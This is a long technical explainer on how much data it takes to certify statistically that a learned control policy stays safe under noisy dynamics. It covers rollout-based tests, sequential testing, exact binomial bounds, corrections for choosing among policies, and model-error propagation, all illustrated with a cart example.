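# How much data it takes to verify that a learned control policy is safe under noisy dynamics

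## What is verified, from which data, and with what verdict

A control policy is a rule that uses a machine's current state to choose an action, such as how hard to brake, how far to tilt a rotor, or how much current to send to a heater. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand, but many now use machine learning to obtain them from simulated trial and error or from recordings of human operators. Learning a policy this way does not show that it is safe. A verifier (a person or, more often, a program) takes the learned policy and a description of what must not happen, and tries to show that the unsafe event is rare enough.

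With a complete mathematical model of the machine, the verifier can compute whether the policy is safe. Usually there is no complete model. Gusts, wheel slip and worn parts make the motion partly random, and their physics is partly unknown, so the verifier has to work from recorded data and can never be entirely sure of the result. The number of recordings needed depends on how close the policy is to the safety limit, how noisy the machine is, what the verifier already knows about it, and which method the verifier uses to derive a guarantee from the data.

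### The closed loop and its violation probability

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x(t) collects the numbers that describe the machine at step t, such as position and speed. The policy π turns the state into an action, random noise w(t) acts on the machine as well, and the dynamics f produce the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)).

The closed loop is the system together with the policy that controls it. Researchers usually assume that the noise values at different steps are independent draws from one distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.).

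The noise w is process noise, which moves the machine, and its standard deviation is σ. Measurement noise is error in the sensor reading. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) puts it in a separate equation from the equation of motion. A wrong reading does not itself move the machine, but a policy that acts on the reading will pass the error on to the next action.

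Defining safety also requires choosing a safe set, which contains the acceptable states, and a horizon H, the number of steps over which the claim should hold. The violation probability q is the chance that the closed loop, from a given start, leaves the safe set at some step from 1 to H. The allowed violation probability q_max is the largest q that counts as safe, and the margin is Δ = q_max − q. The verifier is given q_max but not q, so the margin is unknown in advance, even though the amount of data needed depends on it.

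A safety verdict has to state its time horizon. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) studied systems whose noise stays within a known bounded set and can come arbitrarily close to any value in it. They proved that such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever, from at least one starting state, exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a region that no possible disturbance can push the state out of. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if it is simply added to the motion, every step has some small chance of taking the state out of any bounded safe set, and over unlimited time the probability q of leaving is 1.

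### A running example

One system is small enough to solve on paper. A cart should follow a line, and x is its sideways offset. Left alone, the cart keeps its offset apart from random pushes. The policy π(x) = −0.1x corrects a tenth of the offset at each step, which gives the closed loop

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), with w Gaussian and mean zero.

The cart starts at 0.8, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, the horizon is one step, and q_max is 1%.

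After one step the cart is at 0.72 + w, so it leaves the safe set when w exceeds 0.28. It could also leave on the far side, but that takes a push below −1.72, which is too unlikely to matter here. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

q ≈ 1 − Φ(0.28/σ).

At σ = 0.10, the distance 0.28 is 2.8 standard deviations, so q is about 0.26% and the margin is about 0.74 percentage points. At σ = 0.12, the distance is 2.33 standard deviations, so q is about 0.98% and the margin is about 0.02 percentage points. Both closed loops are safe, but the same policy becomes unsafe at σ ≈ 0.1204, which is only about 0.3% more noise than in the second case.

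### The chance of failure and the chance of a false certificate

Every guarantee of this sort involves two probabilities, which readers often confuse. The violation probability q is taken over the noise that the machine will meet in use, and the confidence 1 − β is taken over the random sample of data that the verifier collected.

In *DARSY*, a paper on a software tool that builds policies with guarantees from sampled data, Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) nest one probability statement inside another. The inner statement is that the system meets its specification with at least a certain probability. The outer statement is that the inner one is true with probability at least 1 − β over the random dataset. They call the outer statement unavoidable for any method with finitely many samples. A policy that fails in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of getting through twenty test runs without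 a failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so no analysis of twenty clean runs can rule out such a policy.

Raising the confidence, 1 − β, takes less additional data than lowering the bound on the failure probability q. In the one-dimensional estimation problem that Tsiamis and colleagues use as an illustration, the required number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/β when other quantities are fixed, and many other bounds have the same form. Going from 95% to 99.999% confidence then takes a bit less than four times as much data. Higher confidence does not make the machine safer, however, because a certificate with 99.999% confidence that q is at most 1% still allows one run in a hundred to fail.

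A stated confidence level also has to be correct. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed tools for statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many random runs of a system. They call a procedure sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated for every possible true value, not just on average across them. Many tools are unsound, commonly because they use the textbook (Wald) interval, which is the observed frequency plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. Safety work normally involves rare failures and few runs, so the data may contain no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. If the true failure probability q is 1%, fifty runs contain no failures about 60% of the time, so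 a "90%" interval misses the true value at least that often.

The confidence also covers only what the verifier fixed beforehand. If a team tests a hundred unsafe policies, each with β = 5%, it should expect up to five to pass. If it then presents only a policy that passed, the 95% confidence means very little. A pointwise guarantee holds for one object chosen before anyone saw the data, while a uniform guarantee holds for all candidates at once.

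The same distinction applies to states. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) prove some results for each state separately and others uniformly over all certified states. For general nonlinear systems, only the uniform result extends to several steps, because a random path visits states that are not known in advance. They add that some earlier papers apply a pointwise inequality to a function chosen using the data, a step that "requires additional justification".

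### What counts as one sample

Papers on this subject count different things under the name "sample", and their numbers are not comparable until the unit is clear.

| Data | One sample | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | One complete run of H steps, with the label safe or unsafe | Start the cart at 0.8, take one step, note whether it is still within 1 |
| Transitions from chosen states | One state, one action and the next state | Place the cart at 0.3, or anywhere else, and record where it goes |
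| One long trajectory | One time step of a single run | Let the cart run for T steps and record every position |
| Disturbance samples, f known | One value of the noise w | Record the size of one push |

Rollouts require the least knowledge of the system. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses them to evaluate robot policies that imitate human demonstrations. Its bounds need no model of the policy, the hardware or the physics, and they don't depend on the dimension of the state. They do require i.i.d. runs, so the tester should write down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting positions before the first run. Stopping once enough runs have gone well violates this assumption, as does testing through sunset while the light changes. Robotics papers commonly report fewer than 50 rollouts per policy, and each rollout provides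 little information. A cart that ends at 0.99 and one that ends at 0.60 are both recorded as "safe", so the data don't show that the first was a near miss.

Transition data keep the actual position. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error, use the term generative model for the ability to request a transition from any state and action (the term is unrelated to text and image generators here). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such access removes the need to explore. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, counts each transition as one sample under a generative model, but each whole episode as one sample when the learner can only run policies from the start. One episode sample therefore contains H transitions. H is 1 in the running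 example, so the two counts are the same, but they differ by a factor of a thousand for a thousand-step flight.

Few physical machines offer this kind of access. For example, nobody can repeatedly place a drone in mid-air at a chosen speed and tilt. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) conclude that methods which need independent samples, or samples on a grid of states, mainly suit simulators. A certificate based on simulator data is a statement about the simulator.

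A machine produces a single long trajectory in normal operation. The samples in it depend on one another because each step begins where the last one ended, and they cover only the states the machine visited.

Disturbance samples give the most information per sample, because the verifier can replay each one from every state. For example, it can calculate that a recorded push w takes the cart from 0.8 to 0.72 + w and from 0.3 to 0.27 + w, without a new experiment. Wu, Wagner and colleagues use this approach, which requires f to be known. Badings and colleagues assume that f is unknown, as is the noise value behind each recorded transition. They extend information from a sampled state to its neighbours with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly the next state can respond to a change in the current one. If f is known and the noise is additive, recorded transitions give the same information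 as disturbance samples, because subtracting 0.9 x(t) from x(t+1) recovers w.

### Certified, refuted, unresolved

A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Certified" means the data establish q ≤ q_max at confidence 1 − β, "refuted" means they establish q > q_max at the same confidence, and "unresolved" means they establish neither.

The last verdict, "unresolved", is needed because a test that must always answer cannot keep both of its error rates low near the threshold. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) describes the common practice of testing whether a probability clears a threshold, with one error rate for wrong acceptance and another for wrong rejection. For any fixed number of rollouts, the probability that the verifier returns "certified" is a polynomial in q, so it is continuous in q. Soundness requires this probability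 to be at most β for every q above q_max, and by continuity it is at most β at q_max too. A policy exactly at q_max counts as safe, so the probability of "refuted" there is also at most β. The probability of "unresolved" at q_max is therefore at least 1 − 2β, which is 90% when β is 5%, no matter how many rollouts there are. If the verifier could not return "unresolved", β would have to be at least one half.

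Statisticians handle this in two ways. Abraham Wald, the founder of sequential testing, introduced an indifference zone, a band around the threshold in which either answer is acceptable. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) gives his two reasons, which are that the choice is immaterial so close to the threshold and that the sample size for a reliable choice becomes "increasingly intolerable". The first reason is hard to accept for safety on the unsafe side of the threshold, since somebody would have to agree that 1.1% is as good as 1%. A band that lies entirely below q_max avoids this problem. The second way is to let the test abstain, as in the agnostic tests of *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019), which can accept, reject or remain undecided.

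A verifier that always abstains never makes a mistake, so a guarantee that allows abstention must also limit it. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) requires that with high probability the algorithm either abstains or is right, and that with high probability it does not abstain. The paper defines sample complexity as the number of samples at which both requirements hold.

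For certification, this becomes the smallest number of samples with which a verifier has probability at most β of certifying any given unsafe closed loop, and a stated high probability of certifying any given closed loop whose margin is at least Δ. Both conditions must hold across all such loops, because a procedure built for one particular system could ignore the data and still be right about it. Tsiamis and colleagues take the worst case over a class of systems for the same reason. In the running example, the verifier will need far fewer samples to certify the closed loop at σ = 0.10 than the one at σ = 0.12, where the verdict will likely stay "unresolved" for a long time even though the policy is safe.

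Many published methods can only certify a policy or return no verdict. A barrier certificate, for example, is a function of the state whose inequalities imply an upper bound on q, and Samari and colleagues stress that failure to find one permits no conclusion about safety. Refuting a policy takes separate work, and a single failing run is not enough. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) treats the search for a disturbance that makes the system fail as a different task from estimating the probability of failure. Under Gaussian noise, the cart always has some possible run that fails, so finding one shows only that q is above zero. Refutation requires a lower bound on q that exceeds 1%.

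### Checking a policy, finding one, and fitting a model

Verification checks a given policy. Design, which the formal-methods literature calls synthesis, looks for a policy that meets the requirement, and it can need far more data. Estimating the average return of one policy to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, up to logarithmic factors. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in the worst case, finding a nearly best policy in a given class can take min(A^H, |Π|, |X|·A) times as many samples, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps per run, |Π| the number of candidate policies and |X| the number of states.

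The gap between the data needed to evaluate a policy and the data needed to find a good one is narrower when the evaluation must be accurate from every starting state. In that case, for systems with finitely many states and a generative model, Chen and colleagues' bounds for the two tasks differ essentially by a factor of A, the number of actions. A team that designs and checks a policy with the same data needs a guarantee that holds uniformly over all the policies it could have chosen, because its choice depends on that data. It can avoid this requirement simply by keeping fresh data for the check.

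Sample complexity counts data but not computing time, and reducing one can increase the other. According to Budde and colleagues, plain simulation needs a constant amount of memory regardless of the system's size, while methods that learn a model of the transitions need memory that grows with the square of the number of states. Yet Chen and colleagues report that model-learning methods reach the best possible sample counts in all the access settings they study, and that many classical model-free methods do not. Finite abstractions replace a continuous system with a finite-state model that encloses its behaviour, and the computation they require typically grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

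Samari and colleagues sort the field by whether a method fits a model. Indirect methods identify a model from the data and then analyse it, while direct methods derive the guarantee straight from the data. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and Wu (2026) take an approach close to the indirect one. They use conformal prediction to turn past prediction errors into an interval, with a stated coverage, around the unknown dynamics at each time step. They then use reachability analysis to check whether the system stays safe within those intervals.

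The direct method for the cart is to count how often it leaves the safe set. If the factor 0.9 is known, an indirect method is to estimate σ from the recorded steps and substitute its upper confidence limit into 1 − Φ(0.28/σ). The indirect method can need less data because it uses the full position in every record, including near misses, but it assumes that the noise is Gaussian. If large pushes are more common than under a Gaussian distribution, the formula can underestimate q, even when σ is estimated precisely. Counting exits does not require this assumption, but it needs enough runs for rare exits to appear, and it supports no claim beyond the horizon of those runs.

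## Why a policy just above the threshold is hard to certify

When the verifier only counts exits, each rollout of the cart is like tossing a coin that lands on "unsafe" with probability q. To certify the policy, the verifier has to rule out that q is q_max or more. This takes about a thousand rollouts if q is well below q_max, but it can take millions if q is only just below it, because the two probabilities then produce nearly the same proportion of exits.

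The comparison only needs to consider the coin at q_max. Worse coins fail more often, so a test that rarely certifies the coin at q_max certifies them even less often.

### The information in one rollout

Suppose the verifier wants to certify a closed loop with violation probability q at least 1 − α of the time, and one with violation probability q_max at most β of the time. We can find the minimum number of rollouts by comparing how probable the same results are under q and q_max.

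An unsafe rollout has probability q under the first coin and q_max under the second, so it changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by ln(q/q_max), which is negative. A safe rollout changes it by ln((1 − q)/(1 − q_max)), a small positive number. If q is the true value, the average change per rollout is

D = q ln(q/q_max) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q_max)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how quickly data separate two distributions. It adds across independent rollouts, so if one rollout has divergence D, N rollouts have a total divergence of N·D.

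The verdict is computed from the rollouts, and no computation can add information to the data. But the verdict is itself a kind of coin, which lands on "certified" with probability at least 1 − α in one case and at most β in the other. The divergence between those two verdict coins is at least

d = (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) + α ln(α/(1 − β)).

Hence N·D ≥ d, so N ≥ d/D. When both error rates are 5%, d is 2.65. When α is very small, d is close to ln(1/β). The inequality also holds for a verifier that decides during testing when to stop, if N is the average number of rollouts.

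When the margin is small compared with q, the first-order terms in D cancel and the second-order terms leave D ≈ Δ²/(2q(1 − q)). The requirement becomes, approximately,

N ≥ 2q(1 − q) ln(1/β)/Δ².

Counting failures gives the same scaling. Over N rollouts, the two coins' expected numbers of failures differ by NΔ, while the actual number has a standard deviation of about √(Nq(1 − q)). The difference is large compared with the standard deviation only when N is well above q(1 − q)/Δ². Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of rollouts needed, while reducing β increases it only logarithmically in 1/β.

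When the margin is zero, D is zero and no N satisfies the inequality. The obstacle found for a fixed number of rollouts therefore remains even if the verifier can run rollouts indefinitely and choose when to stop.

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound of the same form outside safety testing, for choosing which of two treatments suits each type of person. The number of observations in their bound grows with the variance of the outcomes and with the inverse square of the smallest treatment effect. It is infinite if some type responds equally to both treatments and the algorithm must still choose the best one for everybody.

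These limits apply only to rollouts labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Limits counted in transitions depend on how errors in the learned dynamics affect q.

### The cart at two noise levels

The table applies these formulas to the running example, with q_max at 1% and 5% error on each side.

| | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability q | 0.256% | 0.982% |
| Margin Δ, in percentage points | 0.744 | 0.018 |
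| Information per rollout, D | 0.0040 | 0.0000017 |
| Lower bound on the average number of rollouts | 665 | 1.5 million |
| Smallest test with a fixed number of rollouts | 1,182 | about 3.1 million |
| Chance that 299 rollouts are all safe | 47% | 5.2% |

At σ = 0.10 the margin is larger than q, so the small-margin approximation is poor and the table uses the exact D. The test with 1,182 rollouts certifies the policy if at most six of them leave the safe set. A closed loop exactly at the limit would average about twelve exits and would have six or fewer just under 5% of the time. The cart averages three exits and has more than six about 3.5% of the time.

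At σ = 0.12, the expected number of exits in 3.1 million rollouts is about 30,550, compared with about 31,120 for a closed loop at the limit. The difference of roughly 575 exits is 3.3 times the standard deviation of the count, which is just enough for a 5% chance of error on each side.

At one rollout a minute, the first test takes about twenty hours and the second almost six years. The second test would also need an implausibly stable machine. A 0.3% increase in σ makes the policy unsafe, so the noise would have to stay constant to within 0.3% for the whole six years for the rollouts to come from one distribution.

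A strict failure limit requires many rollouts even when the policy's failure rate is well below it in relative terms. A policy that fails a quarter as often as allowed needs 1,182 rollouts at a limit of 1%, the same as the cart at σ = 0.10. At a limit of one in a million, it needs about 11.8 million, because the verifier still has to observe a handful of failures and they are ten thousand times rarer.

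### What 299 clean runs establish

A much smaller sample, 299 rollouts, is also in common use. If the true violation probability is 1%, the chance that all 299 are safe is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. So 299 rollouts without a failure support the claim "at most 1%" at 95% confidence, whatever the margin.

This calculation leaves out the margin because requiring 299 rollouts without an exit limits only the chance of a false certificate. It does not ensure that a safe policy will pass. The cart at σ = 0.10 completes 299 rollouts without an exit in 47% of attempts. The cart at σ = 0.12 is also safe but does so in only 5.2% of attempts, barely more often than a policy exactly at the limit.

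*Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) describes a zero-failure test by the failure rate at which it rejects a policy half the time, which is 1 − (1/2)^(1/N) for N rollouts. For 299 rollouts, this is 0.23%. To pass 95% of the time, a policy has to fail in no more than about one run in 5,800. A test with so few rollouts is therefore useful mainly for policies that are far safer than the limit requires. A team also cannot keep restarting the count after each failure until it gets a series with none, since each new series gives an unsafe policy another chance of up to 5% of passing.

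No cleverer procedure can reduce the 299. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies how large a clean record, one without a single event, must be to certify a risk limit. The paper is about evaluating AI agents, and the event is the completion of a dangerous task. The evaluator may choose each test based on earlier results and may return "unresolved". In the simplest case, where one event is tested directly, the lower bound on the average size of a clean record is ln(β)/ln(1 − q_max), which is 298.07 for the cart's limit.

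Fewer tests can be enough if the unsafe event requires several rare steps in a row and the tester can start the system just before each one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with four steps, each tested ten times without a success. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these forty tests support, at 97.5% confidence, a limit of 1% on the probability that the agent completes all four steps within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. Testing whole campaigns of attempts directly would take 368 campaigns without a completion to support the same limit at the same confidence.

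The saving requires that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of success in use is no higher than the success rate measured in the tests. The tests cannot check this. It is not enough for the limit to hold on average, because if one hidden cause decides every attempt in a campaign, two steps that each succeed with probability r succeed together with probability r, not r². A crosswind that lasts for a whole flight could link a drone's errors in this way.

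### Indifference regions and tests that stop early

Statistical model checking applies tests of this kind to simulated runs. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes the method as needing only a system that a computer can execute, whatever its internal form, but gives two restrictions. Every choice in the system must follow some probability distribution, which rules out, say, another driver about whom nothing is known. The true probability must also be some distance from the threshold.

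Wald's indifference zone, called the indifference region in this literature, expresses that distance. The verifier keeps the whole region below q_max by choosing a lower end q₀ and requiring a low error rate only when q is at most q₀ or at least q_max. In a single sampling plan, the verifier fixes the number of rollouts n and a cut-off c in advance, then certifies the policy if at most c rollouts fail. The test above with 1,182 rollouts and a cut-off of six is the smallest such plan for q₀ = 0.256%. No general formula gives the best n and c, so software finds them by search.

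A fixed plan wastes rollouts when the answer becomes clear early. Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates the likelihood ratio after every rollout and stops as soon as the ratio crosses one of two bounds. For the cart, with q₀ = 0.256% and q_max = 1%, each exit adds 1.364 to the logarithm of the ratio in favour of q_max, and each safe rollout subtracts 0.0075. The verifier certifies the policy when the total falls to ln(0.05), about −3.0, and stops without certifying it when the total rises to ln(19), about 2.9. With no exits, certification takes 400 rollouts, and each exit adds about 180 more. Three exits within the first 150 rollouts end the test without a certificate.

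If q is 0.256%, this test takes about 700 rollouts on average, compared with 1,182 for the fixed plan. The lower bound is 665, so there is little room for improvement.

Wald's usual stopping values are approximations. Legay and Delahaye note that with these values, the sum of the two error rates stays within the sum of their targets, but one rate can exceed its own target. In their example, with targets of 20% and 10%, the error rates are guaranteed to be at most 22.2% and 12.5%, although simulation found 17.5% and 8.2%. The false-certification rate matters most for a safety certificate, and stopping at ln(β), as in the calculation above, keeps that rate at or below β.

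Neither kind of test guarantees a reliable verdict when q is inside the indifference region. A policy with q = 0.5% is safe by a factor of two, but the sequential test above would fail to certify it about one time in three. The cart at σ = 0.12 would nearly always fail the test, typically after about 500 rollouts. Failing is evidence that q exceeds 0.256%, but it doesn't reliably show whether q exceeds 1%, so the verdict should be "unresolved". To show that a policy is unsafe, the verifier needs another test with its indifference region above q_max.

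In *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019) instead centre the region on the threshold and assume that the true probability is at least a known distance from it. This simplifies the mathematics, but knowing that distance requires already knowing a good deal about the probability being tested.

The verifier must also choose the region before it knows the margin. A wide region shortens the test but leaves marginal policies uncertified, while a narrow one can waste many rollouts on an easy policy. Sequential tests reduce the problem, but *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* points out that the number of samples they take may have no upper limit.

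Budde and colleagues explain why it is unsound to compute an ordinary confidence interval after every rollout and stop once it is narrow enough. The width of the interval depends on the same data as its position, so the guarantee can fail even if the interval is valid at each fixed sample size. One remedy is to divide the allowed error probability α among the intervals. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) uses level α/(t(t + 1)) after the t-th sample, so the levels never add up to more than α.

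Looking at the results after every rollout, however, increases the amount of data needed. By the 1,182nd look, the term ln(1/β) has grown from 3.0 to about 17. If the verifier instead looks after 300 rollouts and each time the total doubles, and applies the same schedule to those looks, the term is about 5.5 at the third look and 8.5 at the fifteenth, after almost five million rollouts. Another sound option that Budde and colleagues describe is to allocate part of the allowed error to a rough first estimate and then fix the size of the main sample. This is sensible when the policy's margin is unknown, because the first estimate can show whether the main sample needs a thousand rollouts or a million.

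### Bounds read off the rollouts

The verifier can compute an upper bound on q from the observed failures, rather than only test whether q is below one threshold. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) gives such a bound for any number of failures. If k of n rollouts fail, the bound is the largest value q′ for which the probability of k or fewer failures is still at least β. Three exits in 1,182 rollouts of the cart give an upper bound of about 0.65%, and six give one just under 1%. If the verifier certifies a policy only when the bound is at most q_max, the probability of certifying an unsafe policy is at most β.

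This is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for proportions, and no bound improves on it without extra randomisation. Vincent and colleagues checked the test on twenty action sequences for a simulated walking robot. They set the failure limit at 30% and β at 20%, and ran the test a thousand times per sequence, drawing ten rollouts each time. None of the unsafe sequences passed more than 20% of the time, and the pass rates closely matched the binomial prediction.

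When failures are rare, the number of rollouts needed depends heavily on the choice of statistical bound. Many tools use the Okamoto or Hoeffding bound, which needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) rollouts to estimate a probability to within ±ε with error probability δ. Budde and colleagues class this bound as sound but inefficient and recommend Clopper–Pearson. To support "at most 1%" at 95% confidence, the one-sided Hoeffding bound requires about 15,000 rollouts without a failure, while the exact calculation requires 299. The Hoeffding bound must hold for every probability, including one half, where the variance is largest, so the small variance of a rare event does not reduce the number of rollouts it requires.

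Rollouts often yield a number as well as a label, such as the closest distance to an obstacle. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, use the worst value among N rollouts as a bound on future ones. With confidence 1 − β, a new rollout will be worse than this with probability at most ε, provided that

N ≥ ln(β)/ln(1 − ε).

The bound can fail only if none of the N rollouts is among the worst ε of all possible rollouts, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1% and β = 5%, the calculation is the same as before and again gives 299 rollouts, but the data now determine the bound. If the cart's largest offset in 299 rollouts is 1.003, the verifier can certify that at least 99% of runs end within 1.003, but not within the limit of 1.

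Akella and colleagues tried the rule on three simulated mobile robots that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds without coming too close to one another. At ε = 2.75% and β = one in a million, the rule requires 496 rollouts, and they used 500. They repeated the procedure fifty times, and in the worst case 1.14% of new rollouts fell below the bound. With six robots and the same 500 rollouts, the worst case was 1.46%. In some repetitions the bound was negative because at least one sampled rollout had failed its task, so the bound was statistically correct but did not certify the robots as safe.

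Neither method's sample size depends on the dimension of the state. Both methods reduce each rollout to a single number or label, and the proof uses only the probability distribution of that value. A robot with more joints may well have a larger q, but estimating a given q takes the same number of rollouts for any robot.

The guarantee is only an average over the starting conditions. Akella and colleagues sample starting states and goals uniformly, so a 1% bound on the failure probability can hold even if the system always fails from a region containing 1% of the starting states. The certificate doesn't protect someone who always starts the machine in that region. Guaranteeing safety from each starting state requires either rollouts from each one or a model that relates them.

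The number of rollouts needed also depends on dimension if the verifier uses them to fit something. The rule of Akella and colleagues comes from a general theorem about convex optimisation problems with d adjustable parameters, and their own problem has only one, the bound itself. At ε = 1% and β = 5%, the theorem requires 299 samples for d = 1, 913 for d = 5 and 1,568 for d = 10. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) fits a region of safe states for a learned policy, using a linear function with one weight per state coordinate and a constant, so the number of parameters grows with the dimension of the state. It also allows the verifier to remove rollouts that violate the safety requirement, but each removal weakens the bound.

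In practice such bounds can be wide. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, used 1,000 rollouts to bound a learned walking policy's violation probability between 11% and 41%. After further training from states where the policy's safety was doubtful, the bounds were 9% and 18%. Part of the change came from a better policy rather than a better estimate of the old one. Both upper bounds are far too high to certify a limit of 1%.

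When the rollouts come from a simulator, Vincent and colleagues add an allowance to the bound for the most that the simulator might underestimate the violation probability. With an allowance of half a percentage point, the cart's violation probability in simulation would have to be shown to be at most 0.5%, which takes 598 clean rollouts instead of 299. With an allowance of 0.02 points, the cart at σ = 0.12 has no margin, so no number of simulated rollouts could certify it.

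### Choosing a policy with the same rollouts

So far, the policy has been fixed before the test. More often, developers have several candidates, perhaps from different training runs, and want to deploy the one that tests best.

Picking the best of several results lowers the actual confidence below the stated level. Vincent and colleagues calculate the size of this drop in the worst case, where all the policies are identical. In that case, if a hundred upper bounds are each valid with probability exactly 95%, the lowest is valid only if all of them are, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

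The correction is to make each bound stricter. If the rollouts for different policies are independent, each of K bounds may fail with probability 1 − (1 − β)^(1/K). If the policies share random seeds, so that they face the same simulated disturbances, the developer has to use the slightly smaller β/K. In a test without failures the second choice gives

N ≥ (ln K + ln(1/β))/(−ln(1 − q_max))

rollouts per policy. The cost per policy grows only with the logarithm of K: for a hundred policies it is 757 rollouts instead of 299. But each policy needs its own, so the total is 75,700.

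Testing on fresh data usually takes fewer rollouts than applying the correction. The developer can choose a policy by any method, such as running 100 quick rollouts for each candidate, and then test the chosen policy on 299 new rollouts. With 100 candidates, the total is 10,299 rollouts, and the ordinary 95% confidence applies because the new rollouts didn't influence the choice. If the chosen policy fails and the developer tests the runner-up, the test data have begun to influence the choice. The correction is then needed again, with K now equal to the number of policies the developer is prepared to test this way.

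Under this kind of correction, reusing the training rollouts to certify a trained policy is almost hopeless, because training can in principle end at any setting of the weights. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln K is about 22 million and the formula requires about 2.2 billion clean rollouts. Finer measures of complexity can reduce this number, but using 299 fresh rollouts makes the correction unnecessary.

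### Knowing that a good policy exists

Data spread over many policies can sometimes show that at least one of them is safe. Suppose a developer runs each of a hundred policies three times and sees no failure in the 300 rollouts. If every policy had a violation probability above 1%, the chance of this result would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that at least one policy has a violation probability of 1% or less. But three clean rollouts give almost no evidence about any particular policy, so the developer cannot tell which one meets that limit.

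Bastani and colleagues study this gap formally in the treatment problem described earlier. They compare three tasks: finding the best policy for assigning treatments, finding a policy that improves on giving everybody the same treatment, and deciding whether such a policy exists. A solution to each task solves the next one, so the later tasks never need more data than the earlier ones. It is harder to determine whether they can need less.

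For the last two tasks the answer is yes, under particular conditions. There are k types of people, the outcomes are Gaussian with known variances, and the dataset contains n observations for each combination of type and treatment. The gap appears in a specially constructed family of cases with very many types, where a minority benefits from the treatment and the types differ in how noisy their outcomes are. In these cases n = 1 is enough to establish that an improving policy exists, because the test pools weak evidence from all the types, but finding one requires n to grow as a small power of k.

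That second result covers only "monotone" algorithms. If such an algorithm treats one type, it must also treat every type whose estimated effect is at least as large relative to its noise. By chance, many types that do not benefit will look as good as those that do, and treating them cancels the gain. The paper calls monotonicity a natural requirement, but it does not show that an algorithm without it would face the same obstacle.

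The result does not carry over directly to safety certification, where the developer can usually choose which policies to test. In the example with a hundred policies, 299 clean rollouts of a single policy would have certified that policy, using no more rollouts in total than it takes to learn that some unidentified member of the group is safe. The distinction is most useful when the data already exist and are spread thinly across many policies. Evidence that a safe candidate is among them can then justify running a fresh test, but only that test can certify the policy the developer wants to deploy.

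## How errors in the learned dynamics become errors in the safety estimate

A verifier can also fit a model to recorded transitions and compute the policy's violation probability in that model. The result, q̂, differs from the true q because the fitted probabilities are slightly wrong at every step. If the verifier can show that the difference is at most E, it can certify the policy when q̂ + E is at most q_max. Since q̂ can exceed q by as much as E, a policy with margin Δ is guaranteed to pass only when E is at most Δ/2. The scaling rules below ignore this factor of two and give the per-step accuracy needed for E to be about Δ.

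### Adding up the error step by step

Suppose the system has finitely many states. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Let η be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true and fitted distributions of the next state.

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, says how this error builds up. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove it by following the overlap of the two distributions, which is the probability mass they share and equals one minus their total variation distance. The real system and the model start in the same state, so the overlap is 1. Each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of it. After H steps the overlap is at least (1 − η)^H, and the distance between the two state distributions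 is therefore at most

1 − (1 − η)^H ≤ Hη.

If the verifier treats an exit from the safe set as final, a run is unsafe exactly when it is outside the safe set at step H, so the same bound applies to q̂ − q. For E to be at most Δ, η must be about Δ/H or less. When each state has only a few possible successors, n samples of a state-action pair give its transition probabilities to within roughly 1/√n, so each pair needs about H²/Δ² samples.

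In reinforcement learning, the lemma usually concerns expected return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error that grows with the square of the effective horizon, because the return also grows with the number of steps. The error in a violation probability grows only linearly, because the probability never exceeds 1.

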